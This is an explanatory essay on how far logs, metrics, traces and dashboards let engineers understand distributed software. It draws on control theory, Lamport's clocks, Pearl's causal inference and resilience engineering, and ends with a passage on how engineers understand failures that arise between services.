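# Observability in complex software: how far logs, traces and dashboards lead to understanding

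## Logs, metrics, traces and dashboards: what they are and what they are for

In software engineering, observability is the ability to answer new questions about a running system from the data it emits about itself. Engineers took the word from control theory about ten years ago, and it now refers to both a practice and the tools that vendors sell for it. The three main forms of this data, called telemetry, are logs, metrics and traces. Companies that run large online services collect a lot of telemetry, mainly so that their engineers can notice and diagnose failures.

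Most of these services are distributed systems, software whose parts run on many machines and cooperate by sending messages. A 2010 paper on tracing at Google by Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, describes them as collections of modules that different teams may write in different programming languages and that can span thousands of machines. Many companies build a single application this way, out of microservices. James Lewis and Martin Fowler's *Microservices* (2014) defines the style as a suite of small services, each running in its own process and exchanging messages with the others over a simple channel, often HTTP. The older alternative is the monolith, a single program that a developer can run and test on a laptop.

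Splitting a monolith into services lets each team release its own service without rebuilding the rest, but a request that used to stay inside one process now crosses a network many times. Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda, in O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* (2022), put the number at 20 to 30 hops for a modern system. They think the hardest part of debugging is now finding the faulty code rather than understanding it.

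Engineers call it an incident when such a system breaks, or threatens to, and people have to respond. At many companies the responders practise site reliability engineering (SRE), running large software services with engineering methods. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded the practice at Google, describes it in the *Introduction* to Google's SRE handbook as what happens "when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". After the incident, the team writes a postmortem, which according to Google's *Postmortem Culture* covers the incident, its impact, what people did about it, its root cause or causes, and the work that should prevent a repeat. A root cause is the fault the team attributes the incident to. Resilience engineers, who study how people keep complex systems working, dispute that there is usually only one.

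### One slow checkout

An invented example shows what each kind of record contains. A customer of an online shop presses "Place order" at 18:04:11 and waits a little over four seconds for a confirmation that normally takes 0.3 seconds. The click sets off work in five services. The gateway receives the request and passes it to checkout, which assembles the order. Checkout calls inventory to reserve the goods and then calls payment to charge the card. Before charging it, payment calls the fraud service to score the risk that the card is stolen.

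A log is a time-stamped record of an event that a programmer chose in advance to write down. The fraud service might write this line when it finishes:

`18:04:15.060 INFO fraud order=88213 score=0.12 decision=approve`

The line records when the service approved order 88213, but not which service requested the score. It also does not show how long the scoring took, because no programmer added a log line at the start. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project that maintains a common standard for telemetry, warns that log lines usually lack this sort of context.

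Logs are nonetheless the easiest records to produce. In *Monitoring in the time of Cloud Native*, which grew out of a 2017 conference talk, the software engineer Cindy Sridharan compares adding a log to adding a print statement. But she complains that the volume of logs rises with traffic, and so does the bill. She also relays a story about an engineer whose machines ran almost twice as fast after the team turned off most logging. Teams can save money by keeping only the useful lines, but they have to guess beforehand which lines those will be.

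A metric is a number measured repeatedly over time. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 checkouts in the minute from 18:04, of which 960 take the usual 0.3 seconds and 40 take 4.2 seconds. The mean is 0.46 seconds. On a chart, that looks like a slight slowdown, although one customer in 25 is waiting more than four seconds. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* therefore advises teams to count how many requests fall into each band of response times rather than rely on the mean. Metrics take little storage because a count takes the same space whether it covers a thousand orders or a million. For the same reason, nobody can work back from the count of 40 to order 88213.

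Engineers usually look at metrics on a dashboard, a prebuilt page of charts. Google recommends four measurements above all others: latency (how long requests take), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full). On the shop's dashboard, the latency chart has a bump at 18:04. Traffic is flat, and so are errors, because every order eventually went through. The monitoring software also compares metrics with thresholds and sends an alert when a value crosses one. If the shop pages an engineer whenever more than 2% of a minute's checkouts take longer than two seconds, the 4% at 18:04 triggers an alert.

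A trace is the linked record of one request's path through many services. It consists of spans, and a span is one timed step with a pointer to the step that caused it, its parent. To produce a trace, the gateway gives the request a unique identifier, and every service passes the identifier along with the messages it sends. Each service also reports its own span to a collector, which puts the spans together again. For order 88213 the result is:

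| Span | Parent | Start (ms) | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gateway: place order | none (root span) | 0 | 4,210 |
| checkout: create order | gateway | 10 | 4,190 |
| inventory: reserve goods | checkout | 25 | 60 |
| payment: charge card | checkout | 95 | 4,080 |
| fraud: score payment | payment | 110 | 3,950 |

The durations overlap because each parent here waits for its children to finish. Subtracting the children's time from the parent's gives the time each service spent on its own work and on passing messages: 20 ms for the gateway, 50 for checkout, 60 for inventory, 130 for payment and 3,950 for fraud. The fraud service accounts for 94% of the wait. Neither the log line nor the latency chart would have led an engineer directly to that service.

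A trace is complete only if every service on the path passes on the identifier. If the payment service had not done so, the trace would have been missing the fraud span, and the payment service would have appeared to spend the four seconds on its own work. Sridharan calls tracing by far the hardest of the three to add to an existing system, because every component on the path has to change, including libraries that other people wrote. Most companies also sample their traces, keeping only a fraction to limit cost, so order 88213 may have no trace.

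### Monitoring and observability

The shop's alert exists because somebody foresaw that checkouts might become slow. Practitioners call this monitoring, and Sridharan argues that it depends on people's ability to predict failures. Prediction is harder in modern systems because engineers build services to retry failed calls and keep running in a degraded state. This replaces a few outright failures with many partial ones, too many for any team to write a rule for each. Sridharan reserves "observability" for systems that expose enough data for engineers to answer questions they did not think of in advance.

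Majors, co-founder and chief technology officer of the tool vendor Honeycomb, distinguishes monitoring from observability in much the same way. In Honeycomb's *Observability*, a short manifesto, she defines observability as the ability to ask new questions of a system without shipping new code or gathering new data. Monitoring deals with "known-unknowns", such as whether checkouts are slow right now, while observability is for "unknown-unknowns", problems nobody had thought to look for.

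In the checkout example, an engineer might wonder whether the slow orders come from customers with many past orders. With metrics alone, she would have to define a new metric that separates customers by number of past orders, then wait for the problem to return. If each fraud span has a field for that number, and the shop kept the traces, she can group the requests by it right away. She might find that all 40 slow orders belong to accounts with more than 500 past orders, and that none of the quick ones do.

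Majors therefore insists on keeping the original events and rejects any system that stores only totals. She also wants tools that can group by fields with very many distinct values, such as a customer or shopping-cart identifier. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda recommend recording hundreds or even thousands of fields for each event. They argue that tools built around metrics cannot do this, because even a few hundred machines make the machine's name an impractical label.

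The three admit that they are vendors, and their definition suits the products that Majors's company sells. They make the same criticism of competitors who describe observability as "three pillars" of logs, metrics and traces, which those competitors already sold. Google's *Monitoring*, part of the company's SRE guidance, does not use the distinction and counts metrics, logs and traces all as monitoring. By 2024 Majors had tired of the argument. In *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?* (2024), she settles for calling observability a property of complex systems, like reliability or performance.

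The distinction is useful, but it is less sharp than the slogans suggest. An engineer can ask about long order histories only if a programmer has already attached the number of past orders to the span. Programmers still need foresight, but they now choose fields in advance instead of questions. This is easier because one field can help answer many questions that nobody had in mind. Under OpenTelemetry's stricter standard, an application is properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation. A team can't know that its application meets this standard until a problem occurs.

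Someone must also think of the question to ask. Sridharan holds that data alone does not solve problems, and that even the best tools are of little use without engineering intuition and knowledge of the particular system. In *The Need for Observability*, a chapter of her later book, she adds that having logs, metrics and traces does not by itself make a system observable.

### Detecting, locating, explaining and predicting

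It helps to distinguish four degrees of understanding a failure. Detecting it means knowing that something is wrong. Locating it means knowing which part of the system is responsible. Explaining it means knowing the mechanism that produced it. Predicting means knowing what the system will do next, including whether the failure will come back.

The alert only helps the shop's engineer detect a problem. Even detection has gaps, because teams tend to add alert rules after a failure has already happened. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google uses AI to run its services, describes conventional telemetry as limited to detecting known kinds of failure. Google now also searches support tickets and social media for signs of outages that its metrics missed.

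With the trace, the engineer can locate the delay in the fraud service. That may feel like an explanation to the checkout team, but the fraud team still has to find out why its service is slow. Google makes the general point that one person's symptom is another person's cause. Suppose the fraud service reads each customer's past orders from a database. The database could be slow, the network between them could be losing data, or the fraud service's own processors could be overloaded. The trace would show the same 3,950 ms in each case. Google advises engineers to time the query at both the calling service and the database so that they can tell a slow database from a bad network.

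The link with long order histories narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify one. A fraud service that fetches past orders one at a time would explain it, but so would a database that keeps old orders on a slower disk. The engineer could tell these apart with an intervention, a deliberate change to the running system that tests an idea about its behaviour. She might move the old orders of half the affected customers to a fast disk and see whether their checkouts speed up.

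Knowing the cause also helps her predict what will happen next. If the service fetches orders one at a time, the delay will grow with every purchase and reach more customers each month. If the disk is at fault, moving the data should end the delay. Google likewise defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives people confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. But prediction does not always need an explanation. A chart of disk usage is enough to forecast that a database will run out of space in four hours, whatever is filling it.

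A team can also get the shop working again without an explanation. Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes in a live system, so a sensible first move is to undo the latest change. If checkouts recover, the incident is over. The engineers can then suspect that the change caused the failure, but they may still not know how.

These gaps matter more as AI agents take over work from people. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools or other models. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents at Google that investigate incidents and, in minor cases, repair the live system without waiting for approval. Google requires the agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for acting and their level of confidence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues claim that this makes every decision fully auditable. They also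 expect line-by-line human review to break down as AI increases the volume of code four to ten times.

People will therefore depend increasingly on records to know what such AI agents did. Detailed records and good tools for querying them may let people explain and predict how a complex system behaves, or they may mostly help people detect and locate its failures. Engineers have been finding out which is true of distributed software for more than twenty years, and their experience is the best available guide to how much to expect from the logs of AI agents.

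## Formal limits on inferring a system's state from its outputs

Observability has an exact meaning in control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines such as aircraft and chemical plants. Control engineers often need to know quantities that no sensor measures, and in the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman worked out when they can calculate those quantities from the measurements they have. Most of the assumptions behind his result don't hold for software, but it still explains why recording for longer, or recording more, sometimes reveals nothing more about a system's state.

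### Kalman's rank condition

What control engineers want to calculate is the system's state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes the state as the least information about a system's past that is enough to predict how that past will affect its future. For a thrown ball, it is the position and velocity. In the simplest case, a linear system with no outside inputs, two equations describe everything:

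`x′ = Ax`
`y = Cx`

Here x is a list of n state variables and x′ is how fast each one is changing. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another. The measurements are y, and the matrix C specifies which variables, or sums of them, the sensors measure. The system is observable if a finite recording of y is compatible with only one starting state.

*Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* derives the test by differentiating the measurements. The measurements themselves give the equations y = Cx. Their rate of change gives y′ = CAx, the rate of change of that gives y″ = CA²x, and so on. Each step adds equations about the same unknown x. Stacked together, their coefficients form the observability matrix:

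```
    | C        |
O = | CA       |
    | ...      |
    | CA^(n-1) |
```

An engineer can recover the state if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning it contains n independent equations for the n unknowns. Rows beyond CA^(n-1) add no information, because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the lower ones.

Suppose the online shop with the slow checkout measures only x1, the number of requests waiting in its fraud service, counted as the excess over the normal level. The fraud service reads from a database, where x2 is the excess number of queries waiting. With time in minutes, let the rules be:

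`x1′ = −x1 + x2`
`x2′ = −0.5 x2`

Both queues drain by themselves, but a backlog in the database makes the fraud queue grow. Since y = x1, C is [1 0] and CA is [−1 1]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. Rearranging the first rule also gives the unmeasured database backlog, x2 = y + y′. If the fraud queue is 40 above normal and falling by 10 a minute, the database backlog is 30.

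Now replace the database with an archive that stores a copy of every fraud decision. The fraud service affects the archive, but the archive never affects the fraud service:

`x1′ = −x1`
`x2′ = x1 − 0.5 x2`

C is still [1 0], but CA is now [−1 0], which is −1 times C, so the rank is 1. The chart of the fraud queue follows the same curve whether the archive's backlog is zero or 5,000, even over a year of recording.

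Kalman showed that the variables of any unobservable linear system can be chosen so that one group affects neither the other variables nor the measurements. The hidden quantity may be a combination of the original variables. For example, if two identical servers drain their queues independently and a dashboard shows only the total queue length, a total of 60 could mean 30 on each server or 60 on one of them. In Kalman's example of an electrical circuit, the current depends on the difference between two internal quantities, not on their sum.

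The placement of sensors matters more than their number. In a three-variable example from *Efficient Sensors Selection for Traffic Flow Monitoring*, two of the variables feed the third. One sensor on the third variable gives an observability matrix of rank 3, which is enough to infer the full state. Sensors on the other two variables give only rank 2, because the third variable affects neither of them.

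A hidden variable can be harmless, like the archive's backlog in the example, which shrinks by itself once the fraud queue is back to normal. *Differential Games for Compositional Handling of Competing Control Tasks* (2026) uses the control-theory term "detectable" for a system whose unobservable variables are all stable; the term doesn't refer to detecting failures. If the −0.5 were +0.1, the backlog would grow until the archive's disk was full, while the chart of the fraud queue looked healthy.

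### How far the analogy holds for software

Kalman's test starts from the matrices A and C, which describe how a system's state changes and how that state determines the outputs. No team has these matrices for an online shop, and if one did, the next release would change them. Kalman also pointed out that when a system's rules vary over time, two models can match every measured response even though one is stable and the other is not. In that case, no one can predict from the responses alone whether the system will settle down.

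Software is also highly nonlinear. Suppose the fraud service rejects new requests once 1,000 are waiting. The chart then stays at 1,000 whether the database is slightly or severely overloaded, so the measurement stops being informative just as the failure becomes serious. *Dynamic Sensor Selection for Biomarker Discovery* explains that, for nonlinear systems in general, observability depends on the state the system is in.

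Size is another obstacle. The same paper examines a model of DNA replication in yeast with 13 state variables. In theory, measuring any one gene makes the whole model observable, but the equations are so nearly redundant that in practice the matrix behaves as if its rank were lower. An online shop has far more variables than the yeast model, and no agreed list of them. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) argues that even in engineering the state is part of the model, and the real system may have nothing that corresponds to it.

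So nobody can run Kalman's test on an online shop, and no product can certify that a shop passes it. *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2* (2025), which describes a monitoring tool, adapts the definition to software as how well people can infer internal state from monitoring data. This turns a yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. The reasoning about hidden variables still applies. If nothing a team records depends on some part of the system, collecting more of the same data or querying it further won't reveal that part's state.

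### Which event came first

Kalman's equations also assume a single time that applies everywhere. Each machine in a distributed system has its own clock, which makes even the order of events hard to establish. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defined order without using clocks. Event a "happened before" event b if both occur in the same process and a comes first, or if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a also happened before c.

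Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. Suppose the inventory service records low stock while the payment service charges a card, and no chain of messages links the two. Then neither event could have influenced the other through the system. The order is only partial because concurrent events have no order between them.

A log still puts a time on every line, and a merged log sorts the lines by those times. In this example the payment machine's clock is 4 ms fast and the fraud machine's clock is 3 ms slow:

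| Event | True time | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| payment sends the request | 18:04:11.109 | 18:04:11.113 |
| fraud receives the request | 18:04:11.110 | 18:04:11.107 |

In the merged log, the fraud service receives the request 6 ms before the payment service sends it. An engineer would notice that this is impossible. She might miss the same kind of error if the lines recorded a slow query on one machine and a configuration change on another. If the query appears 3 ms before the change, she may rule out the change as the cause, even though either event could have come first when the clocks differ by 7 ms.

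Lamport worked out how closely clocks must agree to prevent such reversals. In practice, any two clocks must differ by less than the time the fastest message takes, which is 1 ms here. Ordinary quartz clocks do not stay that close unaided. *Time*, a Princeton lecture by Lloyd and Freedman (2025), gives their accuracy as about one part per million, or a second of drift in 12 days. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would be 7 ms apart after about an hour, so machines have to keep correcting them. The lecture also describes a build tool that wrongly skips a changed file because another machine's clock gave the file too early a time.

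Lamport's alternative is a logical clock, which is a counter. Each process increases its counter between events and attaches the value to every message, and the recipient moves its own counter past that value. If event a happened before event b, a always has the smaller number, but a smaller number does not prove that one event happened before another. Suppose two successive payment events are both concurrent with one inventory event. If a smaller number always proved precedence, the inventory event would need the same number as each payment event, which is impossible because the two payment events must have different numbers.

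Vector clocks show whether one event happened before another or the two were concurrent. *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) dates them to 1989. Each process keeps a list with one counter for every process and sends the list with each message. Suppose the payment service sends its request at [1,0], counting payment events first and fraud events second. The fraud service logs a line about another order at [0,1], then receives the request at [1,2]. No entry in [1,0] is larger than its counterpart in [1,2], so the sending happened before the receipt. But [1,0] and [0,1] each have one larger entry, so the sending and the logging of the other order are concurrent.

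For a single request, a trace gives a similar result with less overhead. The fraud span has a pointer to the payment span, and the pointer is correct no matter how much the clocks disagree. But a trace doesn't help with influences between requests. If order 88213 waited because another customer's query had locked a database table, the order's trace may contain nothing that points to that query.

Both methods also miss influences that travel outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone submits a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who submits a second request. The second request can get the earlier timestamp because no computer has a record of the call. Also, "happened before" means only that one event could have affected another, not that it did.

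### Different causes, identical logs

Lamport notes that without physical time, no one can tell whether a silent process has crashed or is only pausing. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the general situation as a mapping from everything a system does to the records it emits. The mapping omits whatever nobody instrumented, so different histories can produce the same records. The paper's own logging system uses digital signatures to show whether anyone has altered or dropped a record after the collector accepted it. The paper acknowledges that these signatures prove nothing about activity that no code recorded.

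Suppose the shop's payment service writes these two lines while trying to charge a card:

`18:20:03.000 charge order=90144 amount=60.00 sent`
`18:20:08.000 charge order=90144 no reply after 5 s`

The payment service writes the same two log lines for order 90144 whether its request never reached the card company or the company charged the card and its reply got lost. Sending a new charge is right in the first case but bills the customer twice in the second. No query of the log can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to make a new measurement by asking the card company whether it has a charge for the order.

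The branch of control theory that studies sequences of events has a precise version of this condition. According to *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015), a fault is not diagnosable if a run with the fault and a run without it can produce the same observable sequence forever. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) distinguishes detecting a fault from the harder requirement of identifying its type. The shop's log meets only the easier requirement, since an engineer can see that something went wrong with the charge but not which of the two faults occurred.

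### Seeing and doing

Even a very long record of normal operation may not show what causes what. Suppose the shop's metrics cover 1,000 minutes. In 100 of them, the database is slow and the payment service retries an unusual number of queries. In the other 900, neither happens. The slow database may be making queries time out, so the payment service retries them. A bug in the payment service may be setting off retries that overload the database. Or a faulty network may be causing both. Per-minute metrics do not show whether the slowdown or the retries came first within a minute.

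The explanations predict different results if the team switches retries off for another 1,000 minutes:

| Explanation | Slow minutes with retries on | Slow minutes with retries off |
|---|---|---|
| Slow database causes retries | 100 | 100 |
| Retries slow the database | 100 | 0 |
| Faulty network causes both | 100 | 100 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed mathematical notation for this distinction. P(slow | no retries) is the probability that the database is slow in minutes that happen to have no retries, which is zero in the existing metrics. P(slow | do(no retries)) is the probability that it is slow when somebody prevents retries, which is 10% under two of the explanations and zero under the other. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) argues that passive observation alone cannot determine the second kind of probability,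 however much data there is.

An experiment by Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, illustrates how a perfect record can mislead. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but they could have been using either shape or colour, since both rules gave the same answers. When the researchers edited single digits so that shape and colour could give different answers, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time. A rule using only colour would have differed from it equally often.

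Pearl places counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, above questions about seeing and doing. He argues that experiments alone cannot answer them, because nobody can rerun the same case with a different choice. When engineers blame an outage on Tuesday's release in a postmortem, they are claiming that the outage would not have happened without the release. Engineers have an advantage over doctors because they can replay Tuesday's requests on a copy of the system, but the copy has to reproduce whatever mattered, including the load and the timing.

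### How much an engineer needs to know

Engineers can fairly object that they never start from data alone. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that observations alone almost always leave questions about interventions open, but they also show that partial knowledge of the mechanism can make those questions answerable. Someone who knows the mechanism completely can simulate any intervention. Unlike a doctor, an engineer can learn the mechanism from source code, for example by checking what triggers a retry in the payment service.

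With even a rough diagram of what affects what, observational records can be enough to work out the effect of a change. Suppose two versions of a fraud service each handled 1,000 orders, and 8.2% were slow on the new version against 2.8% on the old one. The new version got 800 of its orders from customers with long order histories, while the old one got 200. On both versions, 10% of these customers' orders were slow, against 1% of everyone else's. Pearl's method compares the versions within each group of customers, then weights the groups by their share of all orders. This gives 5.5% for both versions, so the release made no difference.

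That conclusion assumes that only customer history affected both the choice of version and the speed. Pearl notes that in a three-variable case like this one, the data cannot confirm or refute that assumption. The assumption has to come from someone who knows how the shop assigned orders to versions.

Richer instrumentation also reduces the number of explanations that fit the record. A gauge on the archive's backlog would raise the rank in the earlier example from 1 to 2. If the card company shared its log of charges, engineers could tell the two explanations of order 90144 apart. But a new gauge or other metric helps only if the failure happens again.

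An engineer also doesn't have to eliminate every rival explanation. If the shop only wants to know whether switching off retries will fix the slow database, it doesn't matter whether the database or the network is at fault, because the answer is no in both cases. Khanzadeh and colleagues use this idea in a procedure that tries interventions for which the remaining explanations imply different results, discards the explanations that turn out wrong, and stops when those left imply the same result for every intervention of interest. On image classifiers, it needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture. Control engineers do something similar when they cannot recover the full state. Devos, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Selection and State Estimation for Unobservable and Non-Linear System Models*, estimate only the quantities they need.

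I think this is a good answer to much of the theory, but Khanzadeh and colleagues can guarantee the result only if the true explanation is on the list to begin with. When it was not, their procedure could certify a wrong answer without warning, and 20 further random tests exposed only 69% of the invalid certificates. An engineer whose list omits the real cause is in the same position, and this is presumably what happens in the failures that people find most baffling.

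Interventions can also destroy evidence. *Automata* recounts a theorem by E. F. Moore about a machine with four states. For any two of the states, some test can tell them apart, but no experiment can always determine which state the machine started in. The first input may send two different starting states to the same state, after which no further input can distinguish them. Similarly, restarting a server may end a failure, but it also erases the contents of memory that would have explained it.

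The theory establishes that some questions cannot be answered from a given record, however skilfully anyone queries it, but not how often engineers run into such questions. The "almost always" in Bareinboim and colleagues' result refers to mathematically possible systems, and real outages are not a random sample of those. Perhaps most outages have causes that engineers can already tell apart using existing logs, or that one repair would fix whichever cause was responsible. Finding out requires evidence from real incidents, including how often engineers had to intervene before they understood what was wrong.

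## Resilience engineering's account of why complex systems are poorly understood

Control theory deals with what anyone could work out from a set of measurements, given unlimited time and full knowledge of the system's rules. Engineers have neither during an outage. Resilience engineering is the study of how people cope in that position and how organisations can prepare them for surprises. David Woods of Ohio State University began developing the field in the early 2000s, after several accidents at NASA, according to a 2019 ACM Queue article he wrote with John Allspaw. Its explanation of why people misunderstand complex systems goes back further, to research on a nuclear accident in 1979.

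### The control room at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. The sociologist Charles Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the indicator showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

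No instrument measured the water level in the reactor core either. The operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was rising even as the core lost water. They had learned to fear a completely full pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core cool, and more than half of the core melted.

The operators had plenty of data. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later told the President's Commission on the accident that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it wasn't giving them any useful information. A printer listed the alarms but fell behind, by more than two and a half hours according to the official investigation and by one and a half according to Perrow. It also jammed, and the operators had to give up some of the data to restart it.

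The operators also had good reason to doubt their instruments, because some were faulty. When a gauge showed a sudden spike in the reactor's pressure, they assumed the gauge was wrong. Perrow thinks they may also have misread a temperature of 285 degrees as 230, because the higher figure did not fit what they believed was happening. They detected trouble at once, but only a newcomer's insight, about two hours into the accident, saved the rest of the core.

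The reactor's manufacturer later produced a log of the accident, accurate to a tenth of a second. Perrow points out that the important readings were easy to see in this log only because the people who compiled it already knew which ones had mattered.

The President's Commission mainly blamed the operators for the Three Mile Island accident. Consultants to the nuclear regulator blamed the equipment's design, the way it presented information, and the operators' procedures and training. In its 2017 report on the STELLA workshop, SNAFUcatchers, a group of software companies and Ohio State researchers, says the accident prompted intense interest in how operators of complex systems deal with anomalies.

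### Interactions that operators cannot foresee

Perrow called Three Mile Island a "normal accident". He meant that certain systems will eventually have such an accident, however hard people try to prevent it, not that these accidents are common. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* names two properties that these systems share.

The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. An assembly line has little of it, because a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a fault at the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more. According to Perrow, its typical features include shared components, feedback loops, and operators who get information indirectly.

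The second property, tight coupling, means the system has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher. An online shop whose services share databases and respond to one another within a fraction of a second appears to be both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow argues that when failures interact in such a system, operators cannot understand what is happening, so they assume it is something familiar and act on that assumption. Better instructions may not help. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to decide whether to cut back the pumps before they could know what kind of accident they were facing. Afterwards, the manufacturer told plants to keep the pumps running. A few months later, following this instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the rule went back to nearly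 what it had been.

The industry also had records. Operators at a plant in Ohio had cut back the same kind of pumps in a similar accident in 1977, and an engineer at another utility had described the mechanism in a memo. US utilities were sending their regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, but Perrow found that the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them.

### What automation leaves to people

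Computers do much of the routine work of running industrial plants, and software runs largely without human intervention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.

Operators who rarely control a plant lose the knowledge they need to control it, because that knowledge develops only through use. They also lack a sense of what the plant is doing when they have to take over. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A software engineer woken by an alert has no such preparation.

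Having people watch the automation does not solve the problem, because experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

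Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge thinks automatic systems should fail obviously. Software that retries failed queries hides failures in the same way, because customers see nothing wrong while the database gets steadily worse.

Her most awkward point is that if engineers gave the computer a job because it decides faster and better than people, people can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator who disagrees with a decision can trace it back only if the computer used methods, and worked at a speed, that a person can follow. Google's rule that its repair agents log their reasons meets this condition only if people can follow the reasoning in those logs.

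### Many small faults

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, condensed this line of research into 18 short points in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Cook was writing about patient safety, but Allspaw, who had run web operations for many years, wrote in a Kitchen Soap post of the same name that everyone in his industry should read the paper.

Cook observes that complex systems have many layers of defence, which usually work, so a catastrophe requires several small faults together, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. Such faults are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and because it is hard to see in advance how any one of them could contribute to an accident. The mixture changes constantly as people repair old faults and introduce new ones. In Cook's view, complex systems therefore always run partly broken.

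Suppose the online shop normally handles 100 checkouts per second, and its fraud service makes 20 database queries for each. Each of the two database servers can answer 5,000 queries per second. One of them fails, and nobody hurries to replace it, because the other has to answer only 2,000. A week later, a new release of the fraud service doubles the number of queries per checkout. Then a sale increases traffic by half, which raises the load to 6,000 queries per second, more than the remaining server can answer.

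| Situation | Queries per second | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 6,000 | 5,000 | Overload |
| Without the new release | 3,000 | 5,000 | Normal service |
| Without the sale | 4,000 | 5,000 | Normal service |
| With both servers working | 6,000 | 10,000 | Normal service |

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the outage. Cook concludes that picking one as the root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and that people do it because they need something specific to blame.

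He also warns that, in hindsight, people think the warning signs should have been obvious. In the shop's postmortem, the dead server will look like an alarming oversight. A week earlier, it may have been one of 30 minor faults awaiting repair, and the other 29 did no harm. An engineer reading the logs afterwards knows which of the 30 to look for, so the logs seem much clearer to her than they could have been to anyone at the time.

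### The line of representation

Cook and Woods also argued that people cannot directly see or touch the software they run. In SNAFUcatchers' report, a diagram of a software company is divided by a horizontal line, called the line of representation. The running software is below the line. Above it are the people who build and operate the software, each with a mental model, an internal picture of how it works. The line consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. People use their mental models to interpret what is on their screens and infer what is below the line.

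An engineer can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate chart. Suppose she is investigating slow checkouts, sees on the orders database's chart that its load is normal, and rules the database out. But six weeks earlier, the fraud team had moved its queries to a copy of the database, which has its own chart. Her conclusion is wrong because her mental model of the system predates the move.

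More telemetry, such as a trace recording which machine answered each query, could have revealed her mistake, but she would have needed some reason to check a fact she thought she knew. Woods and Allspaw report that people often say "I didn't know it worked that way" during and after incidents.

Software engineers, like astronomers, work through representations. Astronomers understand a good deal about stars this way, but the design of a software system changes from week to week. SNAFUcatchers emphasises that mental models of software are incomplete, contain errors and quickly go stale, and that keeping them current takes effort. Woods and Allspaw add that engineers' screens typically don't show abnormal behaviour directly, so engineers must infer it through many steps.

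SNAFUcatchers opens its report with what it calls Woods' theorem: as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one agent's model of it falls rapidly. The theorem is a generalisation from cases in which experts turned out to be wrong about their own systems. It has no proof, and it does not define how to measure complexity or accuracy.

This account is plausible because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of services. Five services form 10 pairs that might affect each other, and 500 services form 124,750. An engineer who can keep track of 50 pairs can know every pair in the small system but only 0.04% of those in the large one. That figure exaggerates her ignorance, because most pairs never interact and her knowledge is not spread at random. She may still be right about the parts she needs, since companies divide their software into services so that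 engineers can do their jobs without knowing the rest.

### Failures in the gaps

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that this division of knowledge becomes a handicap during the worst incidents. In *The demon of the gaps*, a 2026 post on his blog Surfing Complexity, he describes how companies split a system into components with well-defined interfaces, so an engineer has to understand only her own team's service and the interfaces of the services it calls. He thinks the main purpose of microservices is to let the organisation grow.

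Failures can cross these boundaries. Hochstein says that those involving only one component are the easiest to diagnose and mitigate. The difficult ones come from unexpected interactions. Several services may report errors at once, or customers may get wrong results while no service reports an error.

For example, the payment team might decide that if no fraud score arrives within five seconds, orders under $100 can go ahead without one. The fraud team might decide to score the largest orders first when its service is busy. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they let thieves place small orders unchecked whenever the shop is busy. Both services are doing what their teams intended, so neither logs an error, and an engineer looking for a faulty component would not find one.

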